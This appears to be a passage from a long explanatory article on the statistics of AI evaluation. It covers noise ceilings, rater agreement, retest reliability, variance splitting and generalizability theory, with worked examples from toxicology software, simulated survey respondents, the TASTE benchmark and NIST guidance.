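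*Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems* avoids the problem of mixed measures by using F1 to compare both human raters and an automatic system. Three raters had assigned diagnosis codes to medical records. On the test set, one rater's agreement with the other two was 76% and 67%, while the system's agreement with that same rater was 79%. The system's developers had access to the majority's codes and could model them directly, which the raters could not.

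Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated the raters to remove the remaining complications. Each item had a single number, and a higher number made a rater more likely to label the item positive. Two raters labelled the same 100 test items. Each also labelled 500 training items, and a logistic regression model learned from those labels. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 against the raters' test labels was 0.67, while the raters' F1 against each other was 0.58. The corresponding kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16.

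The formulas for yes/no labels predict almost exactly this result. In this simulation, the average of p² + (1 − p)² is about 0.59 and the average of max(p, 1 − p) is about 0.675. The model learned to always give the more likely label, while the raters picked labels at random according to their probabilities and often gave the less likely one.

The two simulated raters assigned labels with the same probabilities, so the experiment also applies to one rater who labels the test items twice. Richie and colleagues conclude that a rater's agreement with their own earlier labels isn't a ceiling either.

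They then tried 54 more realistic combinations of conditions, and in 46 of them the model scored higher than the raters' agreement with each other. This happened even when the raters were much more consistent, with a kappa of 0.61. Making one rater stricter than the other widened the gap, because the model learned a compromise that was closer to each rater than the raters were to each other.

In all eight exceptions, the model was misspecified because the raters' labels depended partly on a second number that the model was not given. In seven of the eight, the model's labels were also partly random, as the raters' were. Richie and colleagues suspect that most older systems were so badly misspecified that they fell short of the agreement among raters, which made the claim look true. A language model used as a judge could lose its advantage in the same way, by missing something that raters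 notice or by giving random verdicts.

Agreement is still informative about the task. *SemClinBr*, a paper on a collection of annotated clinical notes, quotes an earlier team that took agreement as "an indication of how hard a recognition task is" but rejected it as an upper bound.

### Accuracy against a truth that nobody can observe

A system can match the raters' labels and still be wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows how to bound a system's accuracy against the truth using only the raters' labels.

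Xu and colleagues first derive an upper limit on the raters' average accuracy. Two raters who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that a rater is at least as likely as usual to be right when another rater is, which is plausible because some items are easier than others. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. If the average agreement is 0.82, the raters' average accuracy is therefore at most about √0.82, or 0.91.

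The model's agreement with the key is a lower limit on its accuracy if, on the items that the key gets wrong, the model gives the correct label at least as often as any particular wrong one. If this limit is above the raters' upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average rater, even though nobody knows the correct answers.

Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions by asking people to name the most common colour or shape in computer-generated images, where the correct answer was known. Both assumptions held. They then applied the method to published benchmarks. On a benchmark that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the limit for the average rater was 0.879, and the best model agreed with the key on 0.919 of 10,000 items. They were therefore more than 99.9% confident that the model was better than the average rater. On a smaller benchmark of positive and negative sentences,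 the figures were 0.939 and 0.971, but the confidence was only 62%.

Each yes/no item has only one wrong label, so the assumption about the model is that the model contradicts the key on at least half of the key's errors. A model that learned from the same raters' labels may repeat most of those errors, and its agreement with the key would then overstate its accuracy. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions on a small set of items with known answers.

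### How to estimate the ceiling

The formula for yes/no labels requires p, which testers can only estimate. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) propose having many people label each item and using the share who chose each label. The smaller share, averaged over all items, estimates the lowest possible error rate (the Bayes error), and the ceiling is one minus that rate. Because the calculation needs only the labels, a developer could publish a safety benchmark's ceiling and the vote counts needed to check it while keeping the dangerous prompts secret.

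With few raters, the estimated ceiling is too high. If each item has only one label, the share of raters choosing a given answer is always 0 or 1, which suggests a ceiling of 100%. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that the estimate of the lowest achievable error is too low on average, and that as labels are added, this bias shrinks most slowly for items on which raters split almost evenly. They show that the bias is less than 0.3 percentage points on an image benchmark with about 50 labels per image.

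Three raters, the number MLCommons used for AILuminate, are too few to estimate the ceiling reliably. If three raters label an item by coin toss, they all agree a quarter of the time. Otherwise one of the three disagrees, which gives an estimated error of a third, so the estimate averages 25% instead of the true 50%. In both of our extreme cases with an agreement of 0.82, three raters would give an estimated ceiling of about 0.91. That is nearly right if every item is equally noisy, but nine points too high if all the noise is in coin-toss items.

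When people or language models give probabilities instead of votes, the estimate of the lowest possible error can be badly wrong. Ushio and colleagues show that this can happen even if the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. Suppose a tenth of the answers are unsafe and every case is clear-cut, so the lowest possible error is zero. A labeller who says "10%" for every answer is calibrated, but the formula would give a lowest possible error of 10%.

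For ratings, estimating the ceiling means estimating their reliability. If the raters are interchangeable, the choice of method may not matter much. In *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares a model with human judgments about meaning, two methods gave ceilings within 0.005 of each other.

If raters consistently differ from one another, the estimated ceiling can be too low. Maier and colleagues found this problem in neuroscience, where researchers test how well AI models predict brain activity. They compared the usual estimators on simulated recordings with a known ceiling and on real recordings, including scans of 16 people watching an episode of *Sherlock*.

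When every recording contained the same underlying response, the estimators mostly worked well. But people's brains respond somewhat differently to the same film. The estimators treat these stable differences as noise, although a model fitted to each person separately can predict them. Splitting the recordings into halves underestimated the ceiling, but by less as the number of recordings grew. Correlating each person's responses with the average of the others' gave an estimate that was too low no matter how many people took part. A third method extrapolates from small groups to an infinitely large one, and Maier and colleagues think its bias may explain why models often score above their estimated ceilings.

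Noise shared by several recordings inflates every estimate of the ceiling because it looks like a real response. When only a lower limit for the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the raw score divided by that limit.

A safety benchmark's answer key could have the same problem. If one rater is always stricter than another about drug questions, this lowers their measured agreement, but a system given the identity of the rater behind each label could predict many of their disagreements.

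### Why a system can score above the ceiling

The noise ceiling is an expected score, so a system can score above it by chance. If a benchmark has 500 equally noisy items and a ceiling of 90%, the best possible system's score will have a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points across sets of labels, and it will be above 90% about half the time.

A score far above the ceiling needs another explanation. Ishida and colleagues found such a score on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, after other researchers had collected about 50 new labels for each test image. One model, a Vision Transformer, had a lower error rate than the estimated minimum. Ishida's team first suspected that the model had adapted too closely to the test images. It made more errors on a fresh test set, but still fewer than the estimated minimum.

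The model appeared to beat the ceiling because the original and new labels came from different processes. The creators of CIFAR-10 found the images by searching for words like "cat" and then shrank them. The new labelers saw only the shrunken images, so they were less certain, and the ceiling calculated from their labels was too low for the original key. When Ishida and colleagues scored the model against labels drawn from the new set, its accuracy no longer exceeded the ceiling.

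The remaining possible explanation for a score above the ceiling is that the system has learned the key's mistakes. The ceiling assumes that a system's answers are independent of the random errors in the key, which may not be true if the system saw the key during training. If each of 500 labels has a 10% chance of error, about 50 will be wrong, and a system that has memorised half of those errors and answers the other 450 items correctly will score about 95%. Ishida and colleagues and Ushio and colleagues therefore both treat a score above the ceiling as a possible sign that a model has trained on the test items. Relabelling the same items can help to check this, because memorised errors won't raise the score against a new key.

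Having the same raters label the items again won't reveal their systematic errors, such as labelling every mention of a drug dose as unsafe, even in a warning against taking it. A system trained on their labels can learn this error without seeing the test items, and it will score higher than a system that judges the warnings correctly.

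## What happened when systems were said to reach the retest limit?

Claims that a system has reached the retest limit depend heavily on how the researchers measured agreement. Toxicology software beat repeated animal tests on its developers' measure, but probably not on plain accuracy. Simulated survey respondents came fairly close to the consistency of people's own answers. Language models that judged research proposals scored far below the experts. In each case, the noise ceiling was probably higher than the retest figure.

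### Software against repeated animal tests

Regulators use animal tests to classify many chemicals as toxic or harmless, but repeating a test on the same chemical sometimes gives the opposite result. In 2018, Luechtefeld and colleagues reported that their software predicted test results better than a repeat test did. Alves and colleagues published a critical comment in 2019, and the developers replied.

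The software works by looking up similar chemicals. Its developers explain in *The Exposome* that they described each chemical by 74 properties. They then added the same 74 properties for the most similar chemical with a positive result and for the most similar one with a negative result. Machine learning models turned these 222 numbers into a probability that the chemical was hazardous.

*Predicting toxicity of chemicals*, which presents the developers' side, gives results for the six most common animal tests. These tests use almost 600,000 animals a year in Europe. Repeat tests had a balanced accuracy of 81%, and the software had 87%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity (here, the share of toxic chemicals flagged) and specificity (the share of harmless chemicals passed). The software's sensitivity was 89%, compared with 69% for repeat tests.

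That lead is weak evidence by itself, because software that flagged every chemical would have a sensitivity of 100%. The published 81% for repeat tests is the average of their sensitivity, 69%, and their specificity, so they must have passed about 93% of the chemicals that first tested as harmless. The same calculation gives the software a specificity of only 85%, so it caught more of the toxic chemicals but also wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones.

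To convert these figures to plain accuracy, we need to know what share of results were toxic. When a test is run twice, changes from toxic to harmless should be as common as the reverse. Repeat tests reversed 31% of toxic results and 7% of harmless ones, so the two kinds of change are equally common only if about 18% of all results were toxic.

| | Repeat animal test | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 69% | 89% |
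| Specificity (implied) | 93% | 85% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 87% |
| Plain accuracy if 18% of results are toxic | 89% | 86% |

The last row is a rough estimate from rounded averages, and it assumes the software was tested on the same mix of chemicals as the repeat tests. But it suggests that the software's lead comes from using balanced accuracy, which gives the few toxic results as much weight as all the harmless ones together. A regulator who worries more about missing a toxic chemical than about a false alarm might well prefer that weighting.

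Software could in principle beat a repeat test on either measure. Suppose that a toxic chemical tests positive in 69% of experiments and a harmless one never does. A repeat test would then catch 69% of the earlier positives, while software that correctly identified every toxic and harmless chemical would catch them all. That software would also flag the toxic chemicals that tested negative the first time, and these would count as false alarms, so its specificity would be about 90% and its balanced accuracy about 95%. The reported 87% is well below that ceiling. For plain accuracy, the formula for yes/no labels gives a ceiling between 89% and 94%, which is also above the software's estimated 86%.

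It is less clear how the software would perform on a completely new chemical. Its inputs include results from other toxicity tests, which an untested chemical doesn't have. The software could also copy errors in the answer key if a chemical and its nearest neighbour got their labels from the same experiment. According to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the method now covers nine kinds of animal test, and Australia has included it in its new chemicals legislation.

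### Noise and real disagreement about toxic comments

Unlike a chemical's toxicity at a given dose, the toxicity of an online comment depends partly on who reads it, so some disagreement between annotators isn't error. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues used repeat labelling to separate annotators' noise from their real disagreements, then recalculated classifiers' scores.

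Suppose that 70% of annotators call a comment toxic. Two annotators chosen at random will agree on it 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), whether annotators hold different opinions or are all unsure. Asking each annotator twice distinguishes these cases. If everyone is unsure and says "toxic" with a probability of 70%, annotators will also agree with their own earlier labels only 58% of the time. If 70% firmly consider the comment toxic and 30% firmly don't, every annotator will give the same label both times. The further self-agreement rises above agreement between annotators, the more of the disagreement comes from real differences of opinion.

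These two situations should be scored differently. A classifier that labels the comment toxic gets full credit against a majority vote in both. If annotators are just unsure, that credit is fair, because "toxic" is everyone's most likely answer. But if opinions are firmly divided, the classifier contradicts 30% of people, and relabelling won't change that. Comparing the classifier with each annotator's stable opinion reduces its score on this comment to 70%, the most any single verdict could get.

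Removing annotators' noise therefore raises the ceiling, while replacing the majority vote with individual opinions lowers it. A classifier can match nearly all the majority labels and still produce labels that many of the people it serves disagree with.

Repeat labelling can't show whether annotators who consistently hold a minority view are right. An annotator who misreads a sarcastic comment the same way twice appears to hold a firm opinion. It may still be reasonable to count that opinion in comment moderation, but when a safety benchmark has a written standard, an annotator who consistently departs from it is making a systematic error, and a classifier shouldn't lose credit for disagreeing with that annotator.

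### Simulated people and their own second answers

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to answer surveys as particular individuals would. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans about their lives for roughly two hours each. The participants then completed a set of surveys and experiments twice, two weeks apart. For each participant, the model received the full interview transcript and an instruction to imitate that person.

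The main test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour. The simulations chose the same answer as the participant 68.85% of the time, while participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second to get a "normalized accuracy" of 0.85, and normalized other measures similarly.

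| Measure | Simulation | Participants' retest | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (accuracy) | 68.85% | 81.25% | 0.85 |
| Personality traits (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Economic games (correlation) | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Effect sizes in five experiments (correlation) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The simulations got 69% of the answers right. The 85% is their accuracy as a share of the participants' own consistency. The two figures are easy to confuse, but *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites the 85% correctly. The 0.99 for the experiments is less impressive than it looks, because a correlation between five effect sizes ignores their scale. The simulated effects were larger than the human ones in all five experiments, in one case by a factor of nine.

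### Is retest agreement the right divisor?

Dividing a simulation's accuracy by retest agreement is a sensible way to compare it with asking the same person again, but the resulting normalised accuracy can exceed 1.0. Survey questions often have more than two options, so the formula for yes/no labels needs a small extension. If a person gives each answer with some fixed probability, the chance that two answers agree is the sum of the squared probabilities. The best simulation always gives the person's most likely answer, which is right with probability m. Since m² is one term of that sum, m can't exceed the square root of the agreement.

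With a retest agreement of 81.25%, the ceiling is between 81% and 90%. A perfect simulation could therefore reach a normalised accuracy of up to 1.11. The interview-based simulations achieved between 76% and 85% of the maximum, depending on where the ceiling lies.

Memory and changes of mind could both bias this range. If participants remembered their first answers and repeated them, the estimated ceiling is too high. Participants whose views changed within the two weeks lowered the retest figure, but a simulation based on an interview from the time of the first survey might still have predicted their original answers.

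Random guessing would also have had a normalised score of about a third, because it would have been right on 27% of the questions and the retest figure was about three times that. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. The interviews therefore closed about half of the gap between those simulations and the participants' own consistency.

For correlations, the ceiling is the square root of the reliability, so dividing by the retest correlation itself understates a system's shortfall. The difference is small for personality traits, where the retest correlation is 0.95 and its square root is about 0.97. A later version of the paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, uses Spearman's correction instead. It reports a correlation of 0.86 for simulations given both interviews and survey answers,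 or 0.88 after correction.

This version used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. In a comparison of 200 participants, simulations given interviews and survey answers matched the participants' answers 73% of the time, against 61% for simulations given demographic data alone. The participants matched their own answers 80% of the time.

### Accurate answers can make an unrealistic population

A simulation that always gives each person's most likely answer becomes more accurate, but its simulated population becomes too uniform because real people don't always answer that way. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation can predict individuals well and still understate how much they vary. In the later version, even the best-informed simulations had only 87% of the participants' standard deviation on survey questions. They also overestimated the effects in the experiments by a median factor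 of 4.9.

The economic games, in which participants made choices such as how much money to share, are an extreme example. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' choices differed by an average of 0.21 between the two occasions. A model that Park and colleagues had trained on interviews and surveys came close, with an average error of 0.24, by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Simulations that used only instructions had errors of 0.27 to 0.29, about the same as predicting the group's average choice for everyone (0.28).

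Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested whether simulated respondents reproduce the statistical structure of a whole survey. They gave 37 language models the profiles of real employees from a Lithuanian study of 263 people and had the models answer 68 questions about work. Their score combines six properties, including the distribution of answers, the correlations between answers and the reliability of the scales.

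The best language model scored 0.81. A purely statistical model, which had learned from other respondents how answers vary together, scored 0.82. The real answers of the 100 people the models imitated scored 0.89. The 0.89 is a human reference point, not a retest, because nobody answered the questions twice.

The averages hid some large differences. The language models used a narrower range of the answer scale than people did, and a simple classifier could tell their answers from human ones almost perfectly. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a prediction model on the simulated answers and applied it to real people, it did worse than predicting the average for everyone. They also warn that simulated answers are too coherent, which inflates measures of internal consistency such as Cronbach's alpha. A researcher who checked only reliability might conclude that the simulated data was better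 than the real data.

The audit doesn't refute Park's results, because its models received short profiles instead of two-hour interviews. AI systems also sometimes predict answers more accurately than statistical models do. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* describes a system that predicts how groups of people answer survey questions. On questions held out from training, its error was 12% lower than a demographic statistical model's.

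### Can models match experts' judgment of safety research?

In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton introduced *TASTE*, a benchmark that tests whether language models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Nobody had carried out the proposed research, so the answer key consists of experts' preferences.

Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals by Claude Opus 4.6 from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A pair of proposals qualified for the benchmark if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

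The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the answer key 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. Baig and colleagues estimated the 77% by comparing each label with the scores of the two researchers who had rated the same proposal but had not discussed it with the labeller, rather than by having experts take the benchmark.

Most pairs combined proposals written for different research questions, and often none of these other researchers had scored both. In those cases, the team drew one score at random for each proposal, possibly from two different people, and counted the higher-scoring proposal as preferred. These simulated preferences matched the labels 77% of the time. The estimate covers 85 pairs, because the other seven produced only ties.

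The 77% estimate depends on several choices. Removing different pairs to enforce the limit of ten appearances would have given estimates from 70% to 82%. According to the online announcement of *TASTE*, the more usual method, which requires another researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs. Baig and colleagues think their method slightly underestimates agreement because researchers use the scale differently. But the 77% could also be too high, because they justified their filters by showing that these raised agreement, then calculated the estimate from the same ten people's judgments. Before any discussion or filtering, agreement was only 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

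If the 77% is right, and the labels are as noisy as the judgments used to check them, the ceiling for a perfect system is between 77% and 87%. Noise in the labels therefore can't explain a score of 60%. Fable 5 also scored only 64% on the 63 pairs where the other researchers mostly agreed with the label, and 56% on the 16 pairs where they mostly disagreed.

But 92 pairs are too few to measure the gap precisely. If a model guessed at random, its score would have a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. Fable 5's result may still reflect some skill, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed more reasoning. Four proposals also appear in ten pairs each, so errors about them count repeatedly. On the 52 pairs without those proposals, Fable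 5 scored 62% and the experts about 70%, a smaller gap that is well within the range of chance.

Some of the models' errors were systematic. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the research question it was written for, but the models often did so anyway. According to the announcement, Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that combined proposals for different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 60%, the model got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Hiding the research question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

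Readers of the announcement objected that the comparison was unfair because the researchers had discussed their judgments and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators replied that a reasoning model should be able to use its thinking time more efficiently than by imitating a discussion. But the creator conceded that it might be fairer to say that models perform worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so more time might have changed the labels as well.

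Baig and colleagues also tested nine models that came out after Fable 5. These models did no better, scoring between 46% and 59%.

Research judgment can also be tested without using experts' opinions as the answer key. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design and interpret experiments on eight AI research tasks, and measured how much computing power they needed to match the best human attempt. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). *TasteVal* tests how efficiently models run experiments, which is a different skill from choosing promising safety projects, as *TASTE* requires. But experimental results can show that a model is right when the experts are wrong, whereas the same answer would count as a mistake on *TASTE*.

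## Does the logic hold when the test items never change?

The logic of test theory holds for a fixed benchmark, but repeating the same items only shows how precisely testers know a system's score on those items, not how the system would do on others. Some systems return identical text every time when run with fixed settings. Their scores never change, so the correlation between two runs is 1.00, even if the benchmark has only a dozen questions and another dozen would have ranked the systems differently.

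*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) reports retest correlations for a fixed set of questions. Its five tasks test whether language models can detect when they are wrong. Some of the eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, gave identical answers in 40 repetitions, so their retest correlation was 1.00. For models whose answers varied, it was 0.929 over 120 repetitions. Oliveira calls this correlation "code-stability" and distinguishes it from alternate-form reliability, which would require a second set of questions.

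Other results from the probe show problems that the 1.00 does not rule out. Models' scores on one task differed by as much as 12 points between versions 60 and 61, enough to change which model had the best average over four tasks. The automatic scorer also rejected a correct list of the 1998 Nobel laureates in physics because the list included a middle initial missing from the answer key. If a model always gives this answer, every rerun repeats the mistake.

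Identical output may be a stored copy rather than a new response from the model. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had language models grade the same answers repeatedly and found that 99.8% of the repetitions had initially returned a stored copy of an earlier response, because the service relaying the requests was saving and reusing responses. Anand noticed only because each response had an identifier, without which the judges would have looked perfectly consistent.

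### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which separates two quantities that testers often confuse. The report defines benchmark accuracy as a system's expected performance on exactly the items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as its expected performance on all the similar items that the benchmark represents. On a safety benchmark, accuracy is the share of answers that pass, or 100% minus the violation rate.

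Testers can use the same average score to estimate both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the margins of error differ. The margin for generalized accuracy has to account for the chance that a new set of items might be harder or easier. A rerun of the benchmark would use the same items, so the margin for benchmark accuracy doesn't include this variation.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks of science questions, reasoning and multilingual knowledge. Testers usually calculate a margin by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, this method gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy, because it counts differences in difficulty between items as error. By running each item several times,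 testers can calculate a valid interval for benchmark accuracy and a narrower one for generalized accuracy. A generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each system, narrows the interval for generalized accuracy further if its additional assumptions are right.

On GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In each such pair, one model was reliably better on these questions but might not have been better on a different set.

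Two sets of items with the same average score can also differ in how much the choice of items matters. The models scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, their results varied less between repeated runs of the same question but more between questions. The table score would therefore change more than the logic score if the questions were replaced, and less if the same questions were rerun.

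### Splitting the variance

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, expresses the distinction as a sum:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from differences between items, and prediction variance from a model's different answers to the same item. For pass/fail scores, let pᵢ be the chance that the system gives an unsafe answer to item i, and let p̄ be the average of these chances. The sum is then

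p̄ × (1 − p̄) = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² + average of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

The left side depends only on the average violation rate, so systems with the same rate have the same total variance, but they can divide it very differently. Here are three ways a chatbot could average a 2% violation rate on 500 prompts.

| How the chatbot fails | Data variance | Prediction variance | Standard error, same prompts | Standard error, new prompts |
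|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the same 10 prompts | 0.0196 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 points |
| Half the time on 20 prompts | 0.0096 | 0.0100 | 0.45 points | 0.63 points |
| 2% of the time on every prompt | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.63 points | 0.63 points |

The chatbot that failed 10 times one day and 13 times the next must have answered some items differently, unless the grading changed. A single run would not have revealed this. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that with only one answer per item, you can't tell whether a system failed because it is particularly weak on that item or because of an unlucky draw.

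A deterministic system that fails 20 of 1,000 items has zero prediction variance, so if the grader is consistent too, the retest error is zero and the system's violation rate on this benchmark is exactly 2%. As an estimate of the violation rate across the wider population of items, that 2% has a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or 0.44 percentage points, so the population rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1% to 2.9%. Narrowing that range would require new items, because rerunning the same ones would produce the same results.

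Treating ten runs of this system as 10,000 independent answers gives a standard error of 0.14 points, when it should be zero for the fixed benchmark and 0.44 for new items. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, cites a less extreme case from repeated tests of programming ability, where the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends never pooling runs and instead calculating intervals by resampling whole problems. Another solution is to include the prompt as a random effect in the statistical model, as *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) does in an analysis that covers the safety benchmarks BBQ and SafetyBench.

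Deterministic results can also be misleading about the fixed items. Suppose the third chatbot in the table runs with a fixed random seed, the number that determines its chance choices. It will fail on the same ten or so prompts every time and look exactly like the first chatbot. Users whose sessions use other seeds will get unsafe answers to other prompts. Wang calls this way of reducing noise brittle because it works only for exactly the same model.

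### People remember, models can start again

Testers can rarely separate the two kinds of variance in people. Wang notes that people can't completely forget their previous thoughts, just as doctors can't undo a treatment to try it again on the same patient. Giving people different questions avoids the memory effects that worried early test theorists, but then the choice of questions affects the result too.

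Psychologists invented repeat testing for people, but it suits language models better because testers can ask a model the same question in as many fresh sessions as they like. Wang used about 1,000 answers from each model to each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, enough to estimate each pᵢ closely.

A model that has trained on the benchmark's own items is an exception, because that training can raise its benchmark accuracy without raising its generalized accuracy.

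### Comparing two systems on the same items

When two systems take the same test, they share the luck of its items. A hard set lowers both scores, and the difference between them changes less than either score does. Statisticians call a comparison that uses this a paired comparison. For systems A and B,

var(A − B) = var(A) + var(B) − 2 × cov(A, B)

The covariance is large if the systems tend to fail on the same items. The classical formula for the smallest detectable difference, with its factor of √2, assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, so it overstates that difference for such systems.

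Suppose two deterministic systems take the same 1,000-item test. System A fails 20 items, system B fails 30, and 15 of those items are the same. A therefore fails 5 items that B passes, and B fails 15 that A passes. If we treat the scores as independent, the gap of one percentage point has a standard error of 0.70 points and could easily be chance. The paired standard error is only 0.45 points, which makes the gap 2.2 standard errors and unlikely to be chance. Pairing would not have helped if the systems had no failures in common.

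This calculation applies to generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy doesn't require it, because B will fail ten more of these items than A on every run.

Wang measured how much pairing helps. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half the problems have to differ by about 12 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging each model's scores over many answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

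Averaging helps so much because the same problems tend to be hard for models of similar ability, so most of the data variance cancels out when two such models are compared, while the prediction variance remains. On MATH500, the data standard error for the difference between two models was typically less than half of the prediction standard error. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repair tasks, Wang compared two training runs started from the same model and found that the prediction standard error was about six times the data standard error. Averaging 36 answers per task would reduce the total standard error in that case to about a quarter. When Wang averaged results from only five successive stages of training, one run's lead over the other grew from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

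These ratios depend on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction variance was larger than data variance at a temperature of 0.8 (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words). At 0.2, data variance was larger, but the total was about the same. Lowering the temperature had moved noise from prediction variance to data variance, as in the table of three chatbots.

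All of Wang's data come from tests that score whether answers are correct. Pairing may help less on safety benchmarks, because a well-trained chatbot refuses most harmful prompts every time, and two companies' chatbots may have quite different weak spots.

### Fixed and random facets

Wang's sum has only two parts, but a safety score can also depend on the grader. Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced generalizability theory in 1963 to handle several sources of error at once, which they called facets. For a chatbot benchmark, the facets might be items, graders and runs. The system is the object of measurement, because testers want to measure real differences between systems.

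A facet is random if the testers want their conclusion to hold beyond the particular items or graders they used, and fixed if they don't. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats writing tasks and raters as random, because others could have taken their place, and the two types of task as fixed, because every version of the exam would include both. Similarly, AILuminate's 12 hazard categories could be fixed while the prompts within each category are random.

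With random items and graders, the error variance in a comparison between systems is

relative error = var(system × item) / items + var(system × grader) / graders + var(rest) / (items × graders)

The first term covers items that are unusually hard for particular systems, and the second covers graders who favour particular systems. The third covers everything else, including variation between runs. The formula leaves out the items' overall difficulty and the graders' overall strictness because they affect all systems equally. Testers have to add both when they compare a score with an absolute threshold, such as AILuminate's 0.1%.

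The scores on the earlier benchmark had a total variance of 25, of which 22.5 was real and 2.5 was error. Suppose the benchmark has 500 items and one grader, and that 1.0 of the error variance comes from the items, 1.0 from the grader and 0.5 from the rest. Doubling the items reduces the error variance to 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.25 = 1.75, and so does adding a second grader. But with one grader, adding items can't reduce it below 1.0.

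Anand found this limit in real benchmarks. Nine language models graded answers from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5. On the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, the reliability of a single judge's scores could not exceed 0.60, however many items the benchmark had. The limit rose to 0.80 with only the six current-generation judges, so it depends on which judges the testers want to generalise to.

If the testers care only about the existing 500 items, the items become a fixed facet. Their contribution of 1.0 then counts as a real difference between systems, and the reliability rises from 0.90 (22.5/25) to 0.94 (23.5/25) without any change in the data. If the testers also fix the grader, and both the system and the grader give identical output every time, no error remains and the reliability is 1.00. Oliveira's figure is of this kind, so it is correct but applies only to a fixed set of items and a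 fixed grader.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake. Messing's intervals allow for new judges and temperatures, which Messing acknowledges makes them too wide if the target is a fixed panel of judges. In that case, they contained the right value 99% to 100% of the time.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists had a similar debate about words. In 1973, Herbert Clark argued that researchers who tested people on a few words were wrongly drawing conclusions about language in general. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. One experimenter believes that people do better at some task with nouns than with verbs, and another believes the opposite. In fact there is no difference. Each picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests many people. The first happens to pick easy nouns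 and the second easy verbs, so each gets a statistically significant result that supports their own belief.

The experimenters allowed for variation between people, so both results would hold up with new participants, but they did not allow for variation between words. Similarly, if two AI companies each wrote their own hundred prompts and ran them a thousand times, each might show with great precision that its own chatbot is safer.

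Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments of this kind and found that tests which ignore one source of variation can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended, so a 5% false positive rate would become at least 50%. They also found that the stricter tests, which allow for variation in both people and words, are very conservative when one source varies little and can therefore miss real effects.

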